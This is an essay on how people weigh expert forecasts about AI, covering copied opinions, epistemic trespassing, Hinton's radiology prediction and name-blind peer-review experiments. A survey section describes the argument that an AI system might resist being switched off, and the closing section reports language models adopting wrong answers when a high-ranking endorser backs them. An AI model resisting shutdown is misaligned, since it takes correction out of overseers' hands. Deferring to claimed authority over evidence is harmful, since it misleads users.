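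Suppose a listener gives a 10% chance to AI automating most AI research by 2030, which is odds of 1 to 9. Ten researchers then tell him that it will happen. He thinks each would be three times as likely to say so if it were true as if it were false. If all ten had judged independently, he should multiply his odds by three ten times:

(1/9) × 3¹⁰ = 6,561.

Odds of 6,561 to 1 are a probability of 99.98%. But suppose seven of the ten had simply copied an eighth. Then he has heard only three independent judgements, from the eighth researcher and the remaining two:

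(1/9) × 3³ = 3.

Odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 75%. If he counted the copies as evidence, he would go from thinking the forecast fairly likely to treating it as settled.

Followers who do some checking of their own add more evidence than the uncritical followers in Goldman's argument. If each of the seven had checked the eighth researcher's reasoning enough for their agreement to multiply the odds by 1.2, together they would raise the odds from 3:1 to almost 11:1, or a probability of 91%. So the listener needs to know how much checking the followers did, which people seldom mention when they give a date.

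### Whom people say they defer to

*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports an October 2022 survey of 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people discuss AI risk. Respondents ranked the three people or sources they deferred to most on when advanced AI would arrive.

The two most common answers were the respondents' own independent impressions and Ajeya Cotra, each given at least twice as often as any other. Cotra was then at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, and had written a long report that forecast advanced AI by comparing the computing power needed to train it with estimates from biology. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, each named roughly twice as often as anyone lower on the list. When Clarke gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, the order changed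 slightly but the same names stayed at the top.

Clarke put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's report in a single cluster because their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. Someone who named all three people may have felt she was consulting widely, even though much of what she heard came from one way of thinking.

The survey was small and open to anyone who saw the advertisement, so it probably doesn't represent even the users of those two websites. Respondents may also have claimed to have their own view because that sounds better than admitting they don't. The answers are four years old and only about timelines, so they don't show how many people deferred to Yudkowsky on the probability of catastrophe, which was Garfinkel's concern.

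One reader of the results admitted that even views that felt like their own were "very largely affected" by Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates. People around them had repeated those dates until they seemed normal, though the reader would have given the dates less weight if they had been new.

### Separating one's own view from other people's

Clarke had advertised the survey in an earlier post, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022). He suspected that everyone was treating everyone else's forecasts as independent when they all came from the same ten or so people. He asked people to say where their forecast came from, and offered sample wordings for someone who had put their own numbers into Cotra's model after half an hour's thought, someone who followed Cotra because she seemed to have thought about it most, and someone who had no view and no idea whom to trust.

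A commenter recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people told him AI was about to reach some threshold. When he asked why, they said that many clever people they trusted were saying so. He spoke to a couple of those trusted people, who had heard it from other clever people, who had heard it from Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, but the dozen people had added nothing to his forecast and would have sounded just as sure if he had been wrong.

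It also helps if people who have studied the question give two forecasts, one based only on their own assessment of the evidence and arguments, and one adjusted for the opinions of people they respect. For example, a researcher could say that her own analysis gives 2035 but that she would bet on 2032 because several better-informed people expect an earlier date. Anyone combining many people's forecasts should use the first figure, since using the second would count other people's opinions more than once. Someone who wants a single date to plan around, and who trusts the researcher's judgement of whom to believe, should use the second.

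One forecaster puts the chance of full automation of AI research within five years at 50%. They say that their published figures stay close to their personal view, and that taking other people's opinions into account would make their median somewhat later. They also find it hard to separate the two, because their own view formed through conversations with many people.

Ngo saw a risk in comparing forecasters without knowing whether they give their own undiluted views or views already adjusted towards the consensus. Those who publish undiluted views will tend to look more extreme. If listeners then defer to the other group because it seems better calibrated, they will be deferring to people who are themselves deferring, and the people who did the original thinking will lose influence.

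People may also defer without noticing it. Another commenter on Clarke's proposal pointed out that when someone gives technical reasons for thinking AI is a certain number of years away, listeners may believe the reasons changed their minds when they were really deferring to the speaker. The speaker may also have left out counterarguments or never encountered them. Clarke replied that he had often made this mistake himself. Listeners can check by imagining the same reasons coming from an unknown student. If the reasons would then seem much weaker, the listeners are probably relying on the speaker's standing, which experiments on prestige suggest is common.

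In 2026, a newcomer to the field described being tempted to defer entirely to experts. Believing that everyone on the list of experts was cleverer and had worked on the problem for thousands of hours, the newcomer half-seriously considered assigning a forecaster to each face of a die, rolling it, and planning a career around that forecaster's date. The newcomer decided against this because someone who has only adopted an expert's date can't tell what would change the expert's mind, and so doesn't know how to respond to new evidence. Surveys and prediction markets also get worse when their participants copy one another, and choosing whom to follow already requires some judgement about the subject.

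These arguments show that a beginner should understand the experts' reasons well enough to update on the news and add to the group's knowledge. The newcomer did not recommend working everything out from scratch, which few people could do well. A beginner's own predicted date usually won't be more accurate than Cotra's or Kokotajlo's, and she can learn the experts' reasons while still planning around a forecast that gives the experts most of the weight.

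Cotra now defers to others on timelines. She has written that she relies heavily on Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, and on engineers like him there and at METR. She thinks they understand the important conceptual arguments about as deeply as she does and have much more hands-on experience with the most capable AI systems, which she did not use regularly in her own work. Respondents to the 2022 survey named her more often than anyone else, so if deference followed seniority, the engineers would defer to her. Anyone who still follows Cotra on timelines is partly following them, so her forecast and theirs are not independent.

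## Credentials earned in another field

Ajeya Cotra defers to certain engineers on AI timelines because they have experience that she lacks, but eminent people often speak confidently about subjects that others know better. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne named this habit in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019). An epistemic trespasser is competent in one field and passes judgement in another without being competent there.

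Linus Pauling won a Nobel Prize for chemistry and another for his campaign against nuclear weapons, and later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When medical researchers tested the idea and found no such effects, he accused them of fraud and careless work. Companies that sold vitamin C paid for his campaign to promote it.

Ballantyne's other cases are easier to dispute. The biologist Richard Dawkins writes about religion. Philosophers of religion complain that he attacks arguments nobody makes, but they can't use a clinical trial to show that he is wrong about God, as doctors did to refute Pauling. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson has called philosophy useless. The philosopher Colin McGinn wrote a book on disgust that, according to its reviewers, ignored the psychological research.

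Ballantyne defines a field as a set of questions, sometimes a very narrow one, and an expert as someone with enough of the relevant evidence and enough skill to interpret it. The definition doesn't require degrees or posts, and an expert can still be wrong, as Isaac Newton often was. Ballantyne is happy for people to explore other fields, but objects when they form confident opinions there.

### Questions that belong to several fields

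Ballantyne argues that trespassing is common because many questions, which he calls hybridized, need evidence or skills from more than one field. Researchers trying to explain the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, for example, draw on palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. A geologist who realises this but knows little climatology has a reason to be less sure of her answer, unless she has a good defence.

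She might say that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. Ballantyne dismisses astrology on these grounds, although astrologers know things about it that he doesn't. But it takes some study to tell whether a field has nothing to offer or is just unfamiliar, and researchers are often too quick to dismiss kinds of work they don't do. She might instead say that the geological evidence settles the matter, but then she has to explain why other specialists still disagree.

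Ballantyne expects most trespassers to say that their skills carry over. In a 1991 experiment, Samuel Wineburg gave conflicting documents about a battle in the American Revolution to historians and high school students. Historians of other countries and periods did worse than specialists in American history but better than the students, so some of their skill carried over. Other skills hardly carry over at all. Researchers in Brazil found that children who did sums correctly while selling food in the street couldn't solve similar ones on paper at school. Ballantyne concludes that skills carry over less well the more two subjects differ. A trespasser with the right skills may still lack the evidence.

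Superforecasters rely on this defence when they answer questions about AI. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think it works more often than most philosophers recognise. They say a justified trespasser must also know whom to defer to in the new field and take those people's opinions very seriously.

An expert can also avoid trespassing by making a conditional claim. An economist might say that wages for a certain job will fall if AI can do it by 2030, and leave others to judge whether AI will be able to. Or she can work with people from the other fields. Ballantyne suspects that nobody can answer the most important questions without trespassing, and suggests that people who try should at least not do it alone.

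His argument is aimed at trespassers who realise they have left their own field. *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?* (2021) looks for an account that also covers those who never notice, and locates the fault in how trespassers use their authority over listeners who can't check what they say. That problem is more pressing for laypeople, because Pauling's readers knew about his Nobel Prizes but couldn't judge the gaps in his knowledge of medicine.

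### Who decides where a field ends

Noah Smith, who writes the economics blog Noahpinion, asks in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* who gets to call somebody a trespasser. He argues that a field's experts are, in practice, mostly the people whom other members accept as experts, and that a whole community can overrate itself, which he calls squatting. He accuses string theorists of promising for years that experiments would soon test their theory. He also cites a school of macroeconomists who won Nobel Prizes for models that, in his view, bore little resemblance to the real economy.

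Outsiders sometimes correct such a group. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the writer Zeynep Tufekci argued publicly for masks against the advice of the main health authorities, which later came to agree with her. Nate Silver moved from baseball statistics to election forecasting and did well enough that the established forecasters had to improve. Smith also describes a study in which roofers, carpenters and inline skaters suggested ways to make safety gear more comfortable. Each group had more original ideas for the other groups' gear than for its own. This is a good reason to invite outsiders to brainstorm, but a weaker reason to rely on their forecasts, because original ideas are often wrong.

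Smith concedes that many outsiders were also dangerously wrong during the pandemic. Both he and Ballantyne argue from examples they chose, so neither can say how often trespassers are right. Silver's case is persuasive because people could compare his forecasts with election results.

Smith's objection is particularly strong for strategic AI forecasts. No profession has a long record of correctly predicting what AI will do to society, so none is in a good position to tell the others to stay out of the subject. But that gives a layperson no reason to trust the newcomers either.

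### The parts of a forecast about jobs

Most strategic AI forecasts draw on more than one field. For example, the claim that AI will replace most accountants by 2035 will come true only if several things happen, and different people know about each of them.

| Part | What has to happen by 2035 | Whose knowledge bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI can do nearly all of an accountant's work, with real clients and messy records | Machine learning researchers, accountants |
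| Cost | AI is cheaper than accountants after counting errors and supervision, and lower prices don't create enough new work to keep them employed | Engineers, economists |
| Law | The rules let software sign off accounts, and somebody accepts liability for mistakes | Lawyers, regulators, insurers |
| Adoption | Most firms have actually made the change | Managers, economists, historians of technology |

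A machine learning credential covers about half of the first row and a little of the second. Researchers can judge whether a system will read invoices accurately, but they need an accountant to tell them what else the job involves. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the economist Christoph Herpfer, who recalls that people in the 1990s expected spreadsheets to wipe out accountants. Spreadsheets took over the routine calculations, and accountants moved into giving advice.

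Some arithmetic shows how much the other rows matter. Suppose a listener gives capability an 80% chance. If AI is capable enough, he gives the cost condition 75%; if both hold, he gives the law 60%; and if all three hold, he gives adoption 50%. His probability for the whole forecast is

0.80 × 0.75 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.18.

Now a machine learning researcher convinces him that the capability is certain to arrive. His answer rises only from 18% to 22.5%.

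The researcher could reply that he is treating the conditions as too independent. If AI becomes far better than any accountant, it may also be very cheap, firms may rush to use it, and legislators may come under pressure to let them. If he therefore gave each of the other three conditions 90%, he would arrive at 73%. Much of the disagreement about AI and jobs is about whether greater capability would lead to low costs, adoption and legal permission. The researcher may be right that it would, but this is a claim about firms and legislatures, and her training doesn't make her an authority on those.

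### Hinton and the radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would outdo them within five years, but it did not. Kawthalkar's *Should I have become a radiologist?* dates the remarks to 24 November. In a fuller version in The New Republic, Hinton added that it might take ten years, a deadline that has now also passed, and that there were already plenty of radiologists.

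The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, argues that Hinton had the expertise to forecast whether AI would take over diagnosis from images, but his advice that medical schools should stop training radiologists depended on many things outside that expertise.

Hospitals now have too few radiologists. Herpfer says the number of radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% over the decade, while the AI Forecast Ledger cites a count showing 17% growth between 2014 and 2023. Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Patrick O'Donnell and Mike Jones (2026) report in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that the San Francisco Bay Area is also short about 600 of the technologists who operate the scanners.

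Hinton came closest to being right on capability. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes a model released in 2017 that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most such models look for one condition in one kind of image, and their accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital whose scans they weren't trained on. So his forecast was too optimistic about timing even on capability, which lay within his field. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says, however, that AI could replace a great many radiologists now, a claim that AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* disputes.

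The rest of the forecast depended on facts about hospitals. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that staff radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images, though one of Mousa's readers points out that many radiologists now work remotely and do little else. Faster reading also led doctors to order more scans. A health economist could have told Hinton in 2016 that this had happened before. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists became much more productive, and imaging per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs as a result.

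Law and insurance mattered too. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Many malpractice policies exclude diagnoses made by software alone. In Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*, the Spanish radiologist Ángel Morales says European law also requires a radiologist to supervise the AI.

In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in his prediction about radiologists and had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. In a June 2026 interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he said he hadn't expected cheaper readings to produce so many more scans. He also said he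 had based his idea of a radiologist on one former student, who didn't much like people and had found a job in which he only read scans. His account is a good illustration of what Ballantyne means by lacking another field's evidence.

Some people acted on the forecast. A doctor in training who wrote in The New Republic knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions, and so missed one of the best-paid specialties in American medicine. Later students were less deterred, and The Penn Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* reports that the number choosing diagnostic radiology nearly doubled between 2020 and 2024.

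Gans argues that if radiologists are thriving in the job that looked most exposed to AI, other workers should worry less. But radiologists have legal protection that most workers don't, and their mistakes can kill people. Mousa notes that software makes well over 90% of the decisions about removing posts at Facebook and Instagram, where most decisions have no such protection and couldn't kill anyone.

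### Harder cases

Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, and at least one trade journalist now calls him a physicist (Stempniak, *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*). The committee honoured his research on neural networks, so his prize, unlike Pauling's, was for work on the subject he warns about. But people who followed AI learned almost nothing new from the award, because Hinton already had the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Winning the Nobel also didn't teach him anything about the future. Any extra trust in his forecasts since then comes mostly from the fame of the prize, an effect that experiments have tried to measure.

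In September 2026 Hinton addressed a briefing on AI for American senators. His work bears closely on what neural networks can learn and whether they might pursue goals nobody intended, but much less on how governments will react or how many people will lose their jobs. So the radiology mistake is a good reason to discount his forecasts about employment, but a weaker reason to discount his warnings about controlling AI. Townhall uses the mistake to argue against any regulation of AI, which doesn't follow from a misjudgement about the demand for scans.

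Hinton's more recent wording is more careful. In December 2025 he predicted that in 2026 AI would gain the ability to replace many other jobs, which is a claim about capability. But Ma (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get*, reported it as an improvement big enough "to wipe out more human workers". Listeners can extend an expert's claim beyond his field even when he doesn't.

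Herbert Simon was an expert in several fields, but he still got a major forecast about AI wrong. He trained as a political scientist, studied how organisations make decisions, helped write one of the first AI programs in the 1950s and later won the Nobel Prize in economics. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man could do. He also argued that people would still have jobs, because employers would keep using them wherever they had a comparative advantage over machines. In 1985 people did still have jobs, but machines were nowhere near able to do all their work. Simon was wrong about capability, a subject on which hardly anyone had better credentials. Breaking up a forecast shows whom to ask about each part, but the person who knows most about a part may still be unable to predict it.

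*Against Conflating Expertise*, a forum post, argues that the best printing-press mechanic in Gutenberg's day would have been a poor guide to what printing would do to Europe. By the same reasoning, it suggests that the historian Yuval Noah Harari may understand AI's consequences better than Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning. A sceptical commenter asked for other inventions whose effects outsiders had foreseen better than the inventors. The reply offered the internet and nuclear weapons, and mentioned that the novelist Wilkie Collins had imagined mutually assured destruction long before the bomb. The commenter had trouble believing this. The doubt was reasonable, because one novelist's good guess, picked out afterwards, isn't evidence that novelists or historians forecast well, even if technical experts forecast social effects badly.

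Economists have a stronger claim to expertise on questions about jobs. The labour economist David Autor, quoted by New Savanna (2025), says that predictions of AI taking jobs often underestimate how complex people's work is, a point within his own field. For their book *Prediction Machines*, Gans and his co-authors examined radiologists' work and listed five roles that people would keep in the short and medium term, including interpreting the machine's output and overruling it. They left open whether radiologists would fill those roles. But economists depend on AI researchers to judge what AI will be able to do, as much as researchers depend on them to judge its effects on jobs. Herpfer thinks most jobs are reasonably safe for now as long as AI doesn't make a sudden leap to AGI. That condition keeps him within his field, but it leaves open whether the leap will happen, which many of the people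 asking him about their jobs want to know.

A self-taught AI theorist such as Eliezer Yudkowsky has no degree from another field. That doesn't make him a trespasser on Ballantyne's definition, because someone can acquire evidence and skill without formal examination, but laypeople need some other sign that he has them. The AI Forecast Ledger credits Yudkowsky with a bet against Paul Christiano that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did. Winning shows that he gave the event a higher probability than a better-credentialed colleague did, though he may not have thought it likely. Because the bet was about AI capability, it is little evidence of whether he is right about how companies or governments will behave.

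### What AI researchers know about safety

Theorists outside universities, such as Yudkowsky, developed some of the main arguments about AI catastrophe, and someone can build a successful career in machine learning without encountering those arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or at least a year's professional experience in machine learning. About two-thirds were academics and 16% worked in industry. Only 9%, or roughly ten people, were safety researchers, and most of those came from a single fellowship programme. Field had emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading conference, and about one in ten replied.

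Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". One of the safety ideas was instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. According to Field's abstract, only 21% had heard of it, but in the detailed results, 21% knew it well or fairly well and 63% had at most heard of it. Similarly, 58% had at most heard of scalable oversight, which means ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

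Those numbers are less damning when compared with the machine learning results. Just over 40% of respondents had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation or Markov random fields, both standard topics in machine learning courses. Specialists often don't know the terms used in neighbouring specialties. They may also know an idea without knowing its name, since 51% of respondents agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

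Respondents also said how far they agreed with nine statements about AI risk. Those who knew the safety concepts least tended to be the least worried. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. The familiar group had only about 25 people, so 15% is about four. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. Overall, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

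Field suggests that some of the scepticism comes from not knowing the research. This is plausible for the off switch. People have little reason to doubt that the switch will work if they have never come across the argument that a system might resist being turned off because it can't achieve its goal once it is off.

But the same correlation would appear if concern came first. People already worried about AI would read about it and learn the vocabulary, while people unconvinced by the first article would stop reading. The safety researchers probably strengthen the correlation, since they learn the concepts through their job and may have chosen it because they were worried. Knowing a field's vocabulary also doesn't show that the field is right. Astrologers, for example, know far more astrological terms than astronomers do and are far more likely to believe in astrology.

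In a small experiment within the survey, Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings, then asked about the nine statements again. Three of the readings were warnings about powerful technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention catastrophe. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people had read. This counts a little against the idea that researchers are calm out of ignorance. However, the readings took less than five minutes and only 87 people got past them, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. A better test would be to teach the concepts properly to a randomly chosen half of a group of machine learning researchers and compare the two halves some months later.

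Without such a test, a layperson can still ask an unworried researcher what she thinks is wrong with the argument about the off switch. If she can explain why she rejects it, her lack of concern is evidence about the risk. If she has never heard of it, her opinion on this question is worth little more than the layperson's own, even if she is an excellent researcher.

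## How titles and prestige change what people believe

Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize may have made people more willing to believe his forecasts about AI. Public reactions to famous forecasters can't show whether it did, because these forecasters often do know more and may deserve the extra trust. Researchers avoid this problem by showing people the same content under different names.

### The same paper under different names

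Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, wrote a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Other scholars had cited Smith's work about 54,000 times and Inoua's 42 times. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022, *Nobel and novice*) sent the paper out for peer review, in which a journal asks other researchers whether to publish a paper. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some saw only Inoua's, and some saw no name. They couldn't look up who wrote it because the paper had not yet appeared anywhere.

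The journal invited 3,299 researchers and received 534 reviews. A famous name might attract a different kind of reviewer, so the fairest comparison uses the 313 reviews by people who agreed to take part before seeing any name.

| Name on the paper | Reviews | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 23.6% |
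| Smith | 102 | 22.6% | 58.8% |

Showing reviewers Smith's name instead of no name roughly tripled the odds that they would not reject the paper, and showing them Inoua's name halved those odds. Under Smith's name, the paper also got higher ratings on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions and whether the figures and tables, which were the same in every version, were appropriate. Highly cited reviewers seemed no more resistant to the names than other reviewers.

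The experiment used only one paper and compared a Nobel laureate with a near-unknown, about as wide a gap in prestige as two researchers can have, so the usual effect of a name is probably smaller. Inoua's disadvantage also shrank when the invitation to review named him. The reviewers who accepted knowing his name were milder, and their verdicts no longer differed significantly from those on the anonymous version, though Smith kept his advantage.

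Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, tested the effect of more ordinary differences in prestige at a computer science conference on web search and data mining. They randomly split the reviewers into two groups and showed only one group the authors' names and employers. They assigned each of the 500 papers to two reviewers from each group. They counted an author as famous if that person had published at least 100 papers and had appeared at the conference at least three times before.

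Seeing authors' names multiplied the odds that a reviewer would score a paper favourably by 1.63 if the paper had a famous author, by 1.58 if it came from a top-50 university, and by 2.10 if an author worked at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. For a paper that would otherwise have a 30% chance of a favourable score, this means about 41% with a famous author and 47% with an author from one of those companies. Reviewers who saw the names gave about the same average score as those who didn't, so the names changed which papers reviewers liked without making them more generous overall. The experiment ended before the reviewers discussed the papers, so it doesn't show how many papers the conference accepted because of their authors' names.

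The true effects may also be smaller than these figures. Tomkins and colleagues adjusted for differences in quality using the scores of the reviewers who saw no names. But those reviewers agreed only weakly with one another (correlation 0.38), so their scores measure quality only roughly. If famous authors write better papers, some of the quality that the scores missed would look like an effect of fame.

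Earlier experiments had mixed results. Tomkins and colleagues describe one in which Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve papers by prestigious authors, under invented names and institutions, to the journals that had already published them. Editors and reviewers recognised three. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in the methods. But peer review is so inconsistent that some of these papers might have been rejected on resubmission even under their real authors' names. The organisers of a leading machine learning conference later estimated from a test that a second round of reviewing would accept only 38 to 64% of the papers accepted in the first.

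In a larger experiment, Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 submissions to an economics journal to reviewers who either could or could not see the authors' names. Seeing the names made no significant difference for authors at the top or bottom institutions, but authors in the middle did better when their names were visible. An institution's country may matter little too. *The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion*, a review of such experiments, describes one by Harris in which readers rated the evidence in research summaries from 0 to 100. Summaries that seemed to come from rich countries scored only 1.35 points higher than those that seemed to come from poor ones, a difference that could be due to chance. A famous individual's name may therefore have much more influence than a good institution's.

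Reviewers who give a famous author the benefit of the doubt may be reasoning sensibly, since people with long records of good work probably write better papers on average. But the editor usually knows the author's name too. If the editor and three reviewers each judge the paper more favorably because of the name, the author's reputation is counted four times.

Favourable reviews also help researchers earn further credentials. If a researcher's name helps get one paper into a conference, she has a longer publication list when she submits the next. The sociologist Robert Merton described this pattern in 1968 and called it the Matthew effect, after the Bible verse about giving more to those who already have. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compares 71 computer science conferences and finds that newcomers to a conference contribute a smaller share of its papers when reviewers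 can see authors' names. The conferences may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide. Still, a layperson who treats an AI researcher's prizes, employer and publication list as separate signs of ability may be counting one reputation several times.

### How far people move towards advice

A reviewer gives a single verdict, so the peer review experiments can't show anyone changing their mind. Psychologists measure that with a judge-advisor design, in which a person (the judge) makes an estimate, hears an adviser's estimate and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the adviser's estimate that the judge has moved:

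weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first).

Suppose a student guesses that AI will be able to do most office work by 2050. An adviser says 2030, and she changes her answer to 2044. The weight of advice is

(2044 − 2050) / (2030 − 2050) = −6 / −20 = 0.3.

A weight of 0 means she ignored the adviser, 0.5 means she moved halfway to his answer, and 1 means she adopted it. The measure is undefined if the two agree from the start, and it can vary widely if they nearly agree.

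How much weight she ought to give him depends on how accurate they both are. Suppose that their errors are independent, that neither tends to be too early or too late, and that the typical sizes of their errors (the standard deviations) are s₁ for her and s₂ for him. If she gives his advice a weight of w, her expected squared error is

(1 − w)²s₁² + w²s₂²,

which is smallest when w = s₁² / (s₁² + s₂²). If both are typically ten years out, the best weight is 0.5. If he is typically only five years out, it is 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8. His title should raise the weight only if people with such titles make smaller errors on this kind of question, which needs separate evidence.

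People tend to give advice too little weight. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger found in 2000 that people usually favoured their own estimates over an adviser's, and that an adviser could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. They suggested that people favour their own opinions because they know the reasons for them but not for the adviser's. If that is right, people who have never thought about AI, and have few reasons of their own, may move further towards the date an expert predicts.

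An adviser's confidence also affects whether people believe him. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, asked 184 people, mostly students, to estimate the weights of ten strangers from photographs of their heads and shoulders. After each estimate, participants received advice and could revise their answer. The researchers had invented the adviser, but participants believed he had seen a full-body picture. For the first five photographs he was either always right or always wrong, and either about 95% or about 30% sure of his advice. Participants learned the true weight each time. Confidence helped the accurate advisers, but participants gave low credibility ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong.

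In a second experiment, participants either got no information about the adviser's accuracy or had to pay for it. Confident advisers had more influence, whether they were accurate or not. The more confident the adviser was, the less interested participants were in buying information about his accuracy.

Strategic AI forecasts are much more like the second experiment, because it takes work to find out how someone's earlier forecasts turned out. Hinton sounded certain about radiologists, and his audience had to wait years to learn that he was wrong. Someone who confidently names a single year may have more influence than someone who gives a twenty-year range, even when the evidence supports only the range.

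Trusting confident people is sometimes reasonable, because in many of the earlier studies that Sah and colleagues discuss, the confident advisers were also more accurate. But Sah and colleagues also cite research in which confident people gained status more easily. If the same happens in AI research, some senior people owe part of their standing to their confidence, and a listener who is impressed by both that standing and the confidence itself is counting confidence twice.

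### Experiments with messages about AI

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested whether people's response to a message about AI depends on whether it comes from a scientist or a journalist. They gave 2,142 Americans either no text or a short text about AI and the environment. Half the texts explained that AI could save energy, and half warned that its electricity use could rival a whole country's. Each text cited either scientific research or a news article. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive).

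People who read nothing gave an average rating of 8.5. The favourable text raised the rating by 20.4 points when it cited a scientific study and by 20.7 when it cited the news. The unfavourable text lowered it by 28.4 points when it cited a scientist and by 30.4 when it cited the news. The source made a significant difference to only one of the many outcomes, the preference for fridges with AI, and that result could easily be chance given the number of outcomes.

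Readers cared far more about the content than the source. But the two sources were fairly similar, because readers could assume that a news article about energy use was reporting scientists' findings. The texts also named no individual scientist and mentioned no prize, so the experiment provides little evidence about a Nobel laureate's influence.

*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an April 2026 experiment in China in which 635 adults each spent 40 seconds looking at a mock social media post about an AI risk. The post was attributed to an AI, scientists, a government, an AI company, traditional media or a popular online science commentator. Participants rated how credible the information was and how much they feared AI, and they reported their trust in AI and in science before and after reading. The data release doesn't include findings.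 About 106 people saw each source, so the experiment could miss small differences between sources.

In a smaller experiment, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Expertise and emotion*, showed 102 students in China negative posts about AI, with profiles that presented the writer as either an expert or an amateur. Puzzlingly, the students rated AI as more useful and easier to use when the criticism came from experts than when it came from amateurs. Perhaps this is because the expert profiles described people who worked with AI or ran AI companies, and their jobs made AI look useful. Whatever the reason, an expert's standing doesn't always move people toward the expert's view.

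People can also think AI scientists are competent without trusting them. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) reports a February 2025 survey of 1,716 Americans, who rated scientists from 1 to 5. AI scientists scored 3.65 for competence, not far below the 3.91 for scientists in general. The gap was wider for trustworthiness (2.97 against 3.56) and for sharing the respondent's values (2.67 against 3.19). Political ideology explained only about 2% of the variation in views of AI scientists, compared with 17% for scientists in general.

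Average ratings can hide large differences between people. In *There is not one public*, Bhatti and Wald (2026) sorted 927 Americans into five groups according to how they judged scientists' competence, integrity and goodwill. Their survey was about extreme heat and a foodborne disease, but people probably also differ in how they react to an AI researcher's title.

These studies of AI messages and AI scientists measure trust, fear and general attitudes, not belief in a dated forecast. The favourable text in the American experiment included a forecast that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050, but Brodeur and colleagues didn't ask readers whether they believed it. Someone can distrust AI scientists as a group and still adopt one scientist's date for AGI because it is the only date they have heard.

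The judge-advisor design could test this directly. Researchers could ask people when they expect AI to do most office work, show everyone the same forecast, and ask again. They would tell some participants that the forecast came from Hinton, and others that it came from an unnamed researcher or a superforecaster. Comparing the average weight of advice for each source would show how much the prize or the forecasting record changed people's predictions.

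### Language models and expert endorsements

People who can't judge a forecast may ask a chatbot about it, but the language models behind chatbots also respond to titles. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave eleven models multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine. To each question they added a line saying that a person of one of four ranks, such as high school student or professor, thought a particular answer was correct. The endorsed answer was sometimes wrong.

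A small version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54.3% of one set of medical questions correctly with no endorsement.

| Who endorsed the answer | Right answer endorsed | Wrong answer endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | 41.6% | 52.4% |
| Third-year medical student | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| Chief medical resident | 65.9% | 45.0% |
| Board-certified physician | 92.4% | 18.7% |

When a physician endorsed a wrong answer, the model did worse than random guessing among four options and became more confident in its answers. Most of the other models showed a similar pattern, though not always as regularly.

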